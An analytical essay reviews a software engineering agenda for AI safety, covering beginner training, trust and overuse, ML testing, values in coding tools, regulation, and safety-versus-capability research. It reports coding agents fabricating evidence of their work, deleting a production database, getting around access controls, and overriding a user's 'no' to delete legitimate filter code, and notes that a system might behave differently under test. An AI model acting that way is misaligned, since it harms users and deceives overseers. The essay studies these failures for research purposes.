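The reviewers rated 326 incidents high or critical in severity, and 170 involved data loss. More than 65% arose while the agent was fixing bugs or setting up and configuring systems, tasks in which it can change a lot. In 53 cases the agent supported a false claim with fake evidence, such as an invented history of code changes. Al Hasan and Biswas call this "deception" and "fabrication" but say the words describe outputs, not a model's intent.

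These numbers don't measure how often agents fail, because people rarely report uneventful sessions and popular tools attract more reports. The 547 incidents are about 3% of the GitHub issues collected, not of all sessions. The people who file issues also tend to be programmers. A teacher whose app quietly loses data may never notice or report it, so the catalogue probably misses many failures that matter for P8's intended audience.

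Still, some lessons for beginners are fairly clear, such as keeping a backup that the agent can't reach and checking what changed instead of trusting the agent's account. Narrower lessons may go out of date quickly. The number of labels for agents losing track of earlier context fell from 22 in September 2025 to 5 in January 2026, possibly because newer models could handle more text.

It is also unclear whether education is the right remedy. In the survey by Fawzy and colleagues, all three groups had similar views of the code's quality and limitations. The less experienced people mostly differed in how well they could deal with those limitations, relying more on prompting again and having more trouble understanding the code when something broke. Fawzy and colleagues also cite research in which untrained users could not reliably find errors even after an explicit warning. So a course that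 only raises awareness may achieve little. A good experiment for P8 would test whether training helps users catch faults planted in working apps. It should also compare training with changes to the tool, such as requiring the agent to show evidence that it did what it claims, as Al Hasan and Biswas recommend.

### P9: Trust and overuse

P9 is about when a tool should discourage its own use and how to model people's trust in it. Gros and colleagues admit that this conflicts with the usual goal of improving productivity.

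People can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR with 16 experienced developers and 246 real tasks from projects they knew well. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. The developers predicted beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24%, and estimated afterwards that it had cut it by 20%. It actually increased their time by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Outside experts' predictions were even further off, with economists expecting a 39% reduction and machine learning researchers 38%.

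The slowdown itself is probably out of date. In February, METR (2026) reported a second experiment, begun in August 2025, with 57 developers. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers from the first study and 4% less for new recruits, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these results unreliable and thinks the real speed-up was probably larger. Many developers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30–50% of those who did join held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers from joining.

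This complicates P9, because if developers won't work without a tool, researchers lose the comparison they need to find out whether people overuse it. Developers might refuse because they depend on the tool or because they rightly judge it useful, and the experiment can't show which. Self-reports are easier to collect but may be inflated. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR staff, who knew about the earlier gap between believed and measured effects, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

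A tool can save time and still lead people to accept dangerous code, so a better measure of safety would be how often users accept faulty output, reported alongside how often they reject good output. Asking users about trust won't reveal these rates. Fawzy and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 84% of developers used or planned to use AI tools, but only 33% trusted their accuracy.

A tool's wording may matter too. After deleting the database, Replit's agent produced text saying that it had "panicked". Navneet and Chandra argue that such phrases encourage people to credit the system with human understanding and give it too much control. That seems plausible and easy to test by giving one group a tool that uses human-sounding language and another group the same tool without it.

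### P10: Testing machine learning systems

P10 is to adapt software testing to machine learning (ML) models. Few software engineering papers had cited long-term safety work, and most of those that had were in this area.

A basic difficulty is that testers often don't know the right answer. Metamorphic testing gets around this by checking how answers relate to each other. Take a model that reads a hospital record and estimates the probability of sepsis:

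1. Choose a change that shouldn't affect the answer, such as converting the patient's temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit.
2. Run the model on a real record and note its estimate, say 30%.
3. Convert the temperature and run the model again.
4. Compare the estimates. If the second is 55%, they can't both be right, and the tester has found a fault without knowing whether the patient had sepsis.

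The test is easy to repeat on thousands of records, but a model that answers 10% for every patient would always pass, so passing doesn't show that the estimates are accurate. If 1,000 randomly chosen records all pass, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of similar records would fail. That still allows nearly 3,000 failures in a million records, and the limit may not hold for a hospital whose records look different. A failed test also doesn't show where in the model's weights the fault is.

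Testing methods also need to be tested. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that Alfred Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem passed peer review and was accepted for years before anyone found the flaw. A new way to certify ML systems might need similarly long scrutiny before hospitals rely on it.

So individual techniques in P10 can be precise, but no one could finish "ML reliability" as a whole. Its benefit for long-term safety also depends on whether the system is aligned. Gros and colleagues say that better robustness could make *aligned* HLMI more stable. Robustness would also make a misaligned system's bad behaviour more dependable. And a system that could tell a test from real use might pass every test and then act differently.

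### P11: The values in coding tools

Coding tools make choices that aren't purely technical. Gros and colleagues cite earlier work on how a code model might reproduce racial or gender stereotypes in algorithms or user interfaces. A generator might, for example, write a hiring filter that uses gender to score applicants without being asked to. Al Hasan and Biswas found offensive or biased code in 10 of their 547 incidents. That is a small number, but people harmed by a biased program usually never see its code.

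Trying to avoid offence can also cause harm. One developer in the same study was writing a filter to block abusive usernames, so the code contained a list of offensive words. The agent treated the list as a violation and deleted the code, even though the developer had selected "no" when it asked for permission. Most people would probably agree that the agent was wrong. Writing a general rule for when a tool should override its user is much harder than judging this case, and more data won't settle the question because people disagree about the values involved.

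The paper also calls for norms on self-modification and automated malware. One precise rule on self-modification could forbid an agent from changing its own permissions or monitoring, and the operating system could enforce it. The 100 cases of agents getting around access controls are a good reason not to rely on the agent's cooperation. A ban on using AI tools to improve AI tools would be very different, since AI companies already do this.

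The norm for malware is simple but hard to apply, because defenders sometimes need working attack code to test a repair, so the same request may be legitimate or criminal. Refusals also depend too much on how a request is worded. Navneet and Chandra report research in which models refused unsafe operations less often when the request was in ordinary language than when it was in code.

### P12: Rules and safety culture

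Gros and colleagues argue that market forces encourage some precautions but probably not enough to prevent catastrophes. Economic reasoning supports this, because a company pays the full cost of its precautions, while most of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on other people and could far exceed what the company could pay.

Existing rules treat AI coding tools and AI-written programs differently. The EU AI Act places duties on suppliers of general-purpose models, including those behind coding tools, and stricter duties on AI systems in high-risk uses. Navneet and Chandra favour this risk-based approach. But an ordinary payroll program doesn't become an AI system under the Act just because a model wrote it. Rules for particular sectors cover some AI-written programs that the Act doesn't. Medical device law, for example, applies to software based on its purpose, regardless of who or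 what wrote it. A clinician who uses an AI tool to create a dose calculator may therefore be making a regulated medical device without realising it, a case that involves both the third and fourth conjectures.

Culture is harder to assess. Navneet and Chandra say that developers are generally aware of AI safety issues but often lack adequate guidelines. They also blame the Replit incident partly on ordinary human failings. An experimental tool had direct access to a production database and could carry out critical operations without anyone's approval, though software engineers knew how to prevent both problems long before AI agents existed.

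P12, as written, has no criterion for when it would be solved. Parts of it could be made concrete, and incident reporting would be a good place to start. If companies had to report serious failures by their coding agents and the number of tasks the agents attempted, researchers could calculate failure rates, which they can't do from GitHub complaints.

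## The balance between safety and capability research

Gros and colleagues warn software engineering researchers that a more accurate code generator isn't necessarily a safer one. They call the pursuit of higher correctness scores an anti-problem. Their main example is HumanEval, which measures the share of 164 short Python problems for which a model's program passes the tests. They make the same point about user metrics, such as the share of suggestions that programmers accept.

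### The anti-problem

The argument has four steps:

1. Scores like HumanEval's measure how capable a model is.
2. A generator at the natural limit of accuracy, able to write any program correctly, could be dangerous.
3. The field reaches that limit through small improvements that each look harmless.
4. Correct AI code is better than incorrect AI code, but those aren't the only options. People can also keep writing code themselves, which is expensive and error-prone but leaves more time to understand the risks.

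Reaching HumanEval's limit turned out to be fairly harmless. In Gros and Devanbu's later study, GPT-4o did well on a stricter version of HumanEval but failed most of the realistic functions from GitHub projects. Any danger comes from the series of harder benchmarks that follows.

The third step may be too broad, because almost any useful research on code generators brings them slightly closer to the limit. Companies train the strongest code generators, and if they would raise the benchmark scores anyway, an academic who avoids that work delays progress very little. The same academic's safety work could make more difference, since fewer people do it. So the argument seems better as advice about what to work on than as a claim that benchmark papers do harm.

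The fourth step is less convincing now than it was in early 2023, when human-written code was the status quo. AI now generates most of Google's new code, so a company like that is mostly choosing between better and worse AI code. Fewer errors in that code would seem to improve near-term safety, but this depends on how people respond. If the share of bad changes falls from 10% to 5% and developers generate four times as many changes, the number of bad changes doubles.

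Gros, Devanbu and Yu want work on code generators to continue, but they want the share of software engineering research devoted to safety to match the risk that would follow if that capability work succeeds. They don't suggest a figure for that share or a way to calculate one, so it is hard to say what would count as balance.

### Where the boundary blurs

Elsewhere, the paper gives an example of an alignment failure in which a code generator writes buggy code even though it is capable of writing correct code. Fixing that failure should count as safety work, but it would also raise the generator's HumanEval score.

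The two positions are compatible if researchers ask why a program failed. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 problems when asked plainly and 75 with the best known prompt. It could have written correct code for those 15 additional problems when asked plainly but didn't, which is the failure the paper describes. The other 25 problems seem to be beyond it. The plain score of 60 doesn't show how many of the 40 failures are of each kind. Closing the gap of 15 is alignment work in the paper's sense, and raising the 75 is capability work.

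Spiess and colleagues cite an example of such a gap from research that Devanbu co-authored. Models trained on the corrected version of some code still reproduced the old bug when the context led them to it. A program can also fail because the request was ambiguous, which is one reason Gros and Devanbu write about code that doesn't "match intent" instead of buggy code.

Several of the paper's own subproblems would also make code generators more useful:

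- **P1, uncertainty.** Gros and Devanbu give their primary goal as helping programmers "produce better quality code at lower cost". Spiess and colleagues note that only about a third of GPT-3.5's code completions passed their tests. A cautious team without calibrated confidence might accept very few of them and lose much of the tool's help. A company could also have the generator rewrite every doubtful line, which might raise its correctness score directly.
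- **P4, tests.** A developer's tests can select the best of several attempts, or serve as a reward when a company trains the next model.
- **P10, reliability.** More dependable machine learning is easier to sell to hospitals and banks.

A good confidence estimate shows a reviewer where to look even if the generator never improves, whereas a higher score only means there are fewer mistakes to find. But the same technique often improves both, and the researchers who publish it can't control how others use it. Gros and colleagues concede that the boundary between safety and capability research is "not always ideally clear" and ask for work on it. They also mention the danger of "safety-washing", in which people misrepresent how much their work does for safety.

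### Do safety benchmarks track capability?

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to draw the boundary by measurement:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 general benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.
2. They found the weighted combination of these scores along which the models differ most (the first principal component). It captured about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score.
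3. They ranked the models by capability and by their results on a safety benchmark, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. Identical orders give 100% and opposite orders give −100%.

They treat anything below 40% as low. Around half of the safety benchmarks had high correlations. Some examples, scored so that higher always means safer:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
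|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on overseeing AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
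| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge that could help make weapons | −87.5% |

A company could improve the first three results just by training a larger model. Intuition did not reliably predict which benchmarks would behave this way. For instance, some tests of robustness to adversaries improved with model size and others did not.

More capable models did worse on some kinds of safety, which supports the anti-problem's main claim. But the two papers' practical advice differs. Ren and colleagues expect the safety properties that are positively correlated with capability to improve anyway, and want safety researchers to work on the others. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of the study, adds that safety may get only a small computing budget once AI automates AI research, so researchers shouldn't use it on what amounts to more capability. Gros, Devanbu and Yu worry more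 that the extra capability is itself dangerous.

#### What this means for calibration

The study bears directly on P1. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. For root-mean-square calibration error, a close relative of expected calibration error, the figure was only 20.1%. The reason is that the Brier score is a sum of two parts:

Brier score = calibration error + average of q × (1 − q)

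Here the calibration error is squared, and q is the share of outputs that are right at a given level of stated confidence. The second part shrinks as a good model becomes more accurate, whether or not its confidence becomes more informative. Suppose one generator is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence, while another is right 95% of the time and always states 95%. Neither has any calibration error, but the second has a Brier score of 0.0475 against the first's 0.24, a fivefold difference due only to its making fewer mistakes.

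This might seem to undermine the follow-up studies by Gros, Devanbu and their co-authors, which rely on Brier scores. I think it mostly doesn't.

Their skill score compares each generator with its own base rate, so both generators in this example get zero. They also usually compare methods on the same generated code, and Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score may isolate calibration in that case. The measure that Ren and colleagues prefer can reward a forecast that always predicts the base rate, and it gives both generators a perfect result.

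#### Limits of the correlation test

The correlations come from a set of open models from 2024 or earlier, and they can change. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* notes that TruthfulQA scores seemed to correlate less with capability among weaker models. More capable models may also have had more safety training, which would explain some of the correlation.

Success with machine-written proofs (P5) would probably correlate with capability, because stronger models can prove more properties of more programs. A valid proof still protects its recipient no matter what wrote it. A high correlation is a good reason to ask whether progress would happen anyway, but it doesn't make a safety property unimportant.

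### Counting safety papers

The evidence that SE neglected long-term safety is a citation count. Gros and colleagues searched the references of AI safety surveys and chose 44 "foundational" works, looking at those that appeared in more than one survey. The earliest is a 1960 article by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. They then used Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers, to find everything from 2012 to March 2023 that cited at least one of the 44. There were 6,565 such papers, distributed very unevenly:

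| Venues | Citing papers | All papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning conferences | 225 | 24,731 | 0.91% |
| General AI conferences | 87 | 17,906 | 0.49% |
| Language processing conferences | 40 | 15,561 | 0.26% |
| SE journals | 5 | 6,082 | 0.08% |
| Computer vision conferences | 17 | 21,192 | 0.08% |
| SE conferences | 4 | 7,744 | 0.05% |
| Programming language conferences | 0 | 1,550 | 0% |

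One of the four SE conference papers is a journal article that the database misfiled. If SE conferences published such papers at the same rate as machine learning conferences, they would have had about 70, so chance doesn't explain the gap.

Some of the gap arises because nearly every paper at a machine learning conference is about AI, while most SE papers in this period weren't. If 15% of SE papers were about AI, a guess between the paper's estimates of 4% for 2012 and 33% for 2022, the four papers would be about 0.3% of SE's AI research. That is close to the rate in language processing and above that in computer vision. The count is therefore good evidence that SE had little contact with the literature on long-term safety, but weaker evidence that SE was unusually negligent for the amount of AI research it did.

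Citations also miss a lot of relevant work. Gros, Devanbu and Yu acknowledge that much research on robustness and interpretability is motivated by safety but cites none of the 44 foundational works. Their conference figures leave out some safety workshops, and safety researchers often publish on web forums instead of at conferences. *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (Saghi, Sabouri and Chattopadhyay, 2026) found 157 papers on quality assurance for AI systems at three of the same four SE conferences between 2018 and 2022. Almost none of these can have cited a foundational safety work, since Gros, Devanbu and Yu counted only four papers that did.

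Whether those 157 papers count as safety research depends on how the term is defined. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue that tying AI safety closely to existential risk may exclude researchers who are committed to safety but approach it from other angles. The citation count may leave out such researchers' work, although Gros, Devanbu and Yu set out to measure attention to HLMI specifically.

The method also arguably counts too many papers, since one that mentions a foundational work in passing, or only to disagree with it, counts as much as one devoted to the subject. This is partly deliberate, because the authors wanted to catch any consideration of long-term safety, and it makes the low SE figure more striking. However, choosing works that recur in surveys favours older ones, so the method would miss a paper that engaged only with recent safety research.

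### What later counts found

Later counts used different methods, so their results aren't directly comparable with the 2023 figures. One applied a language model to the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted at three machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) from 2019 onwards, and classified 2,328 as AI safety research. The share of safety papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure doesn't include NeurIPS.

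The 2019 figure is lower than the 0.91% from the citation count, probably because far more papers cite a safety work than are mainly about safety. Much of the growth came from outside the established safety community. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had links to known safety organisations or funders, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. Gros, Devanbu and Yu hoped for this kind of wider participation, but in a different field.

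In SE, AI research has grown enormously. Saghi and colleagues examined 4,790 papers from the ICSE, FSE and ASE conferences between 2018 and 2026, and found that the share about AI rose from 13.1% in 2018 to 54.7% in 2025. They sorted the 1,939 AI papers by their stance towards the technology:

- 75.5% apply AI to an SE task.
- 20.2% evaluate AI or support its use.
- 4.3% question the prevailing approach or develop alternatives.

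The last group isn't the same as safety research. It could include a critique of how researchers use benchmarks, while a study of jailbreaks or calibration would more likely fall under evaluation. The figure is also uncertain. A language model assigned the labels, and when two people independently coded a sample, they disagreed about stance on roughly 14% of the papers, which is about three times the group's share.

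The topics are more informative about the balance that the 2023 paper recommended. Code generation rose from 3.9% of AI papers in 2018–2022 to 12.9% in 2023–2026. Quality assurance for AI systems fell from 25.3% to 14.6%, though the number of such papers grew from 157 to 192. There were also 50 safety-related papers on new problems in the assurance or security of language models and agents, such as prompt injection. But in relative terms, research moved towards the kind of work that the paper warns about in its anti-problem.

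Some SE researchers do worry about AI. Saghi and colleagues also analysed a survey that asked respondents what they feared for the next generation, and AI-driven change was the main theme of 20.2% of answers. Only 7.0% of answers mentioned AI when respondents were asked what one change the community should make. The concerns Saghi and colleagues describe include weak papers, fake research, lost skills and energy use, but not losing control of AI. This is only weak evidence about what respondents think of HLMI, because the questions were about the research community.

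### Reception and later agendas

The 2023 paper, which the computer science bibliography dblp lists as a preprint, seems to have attracted few citations. The one clear citation is by Spiess and colleagues, who include two of its own authors. They cite it when suggesting that studying code models might help with the safe deployment of generative models in general. Its most visible effect so far has therefore been on its authors' own research. Citations could understate its influence for the same reason that they understate safety work in SE.

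Later agendas have gone in several directions. *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (2025) sets out research to make AI a more capable software engineer, nearly the opposite of what Gros, Devanbu and Yu recommend. *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) addresses safety for developers who build products on pre-trained models. It found that these developers often had inadequate practices for preparing for a project and choosing a model. Navneet and Chandra call for audit trails, which resemble P3, and for clear guidelines on how much autonomy AI tools should have. They base their case largely on the Replit database incident.

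The closest match is Burns, Elbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Code*, a workshop report for the Computing Community Consortium, which develops long-term research plans for computing in the United States. Several of its nine recommendations resemble the 2023 subproblems:

- Tools should ask users questions to clear up ambiguous requests (P7).
- Models should generate code together with formal proofs (P5).
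- Developers should be able to trace the origin of AI-generated code (P3), mainly because of copyright and licensing.
- Security should be built into generated code, which would leave fewer flaws for the tools in P6 to find.
- Training should prepare developers to specify software and evaluate the work of AI agents. This is related to P8, which is for non-technical users.

Burns and colleagues probably reached these ideas independently. They start from the cost, quality and security of today's software, and anyone who works on those problems will face ambiguous requests and more code than people can review. This supports the claim that the subproblems resemble ordinary SE research. It also means SE researchers may solve many of them without appealing to long-term safety.

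If so, the subproblems that most need advocates are the ones that fall outside ordinary engineering interests. None of the nine headline recommendations is about calibrated confidence (P1) or discouraging overuse (P9). Burns and colleagues warn that less skilled developers may become dependent on AI, but they recommend better training rather than less use.

The two agendas conflict most clearly over human oversight. Burns and colleagues want AI that monitors deployed systems and fixes anomalies "without manual intervention". This would clearly help a company with more alerts than engineers, but it also removes a point at which a person could notice that something was wrong, which is a concern if HLMI is misaligned.
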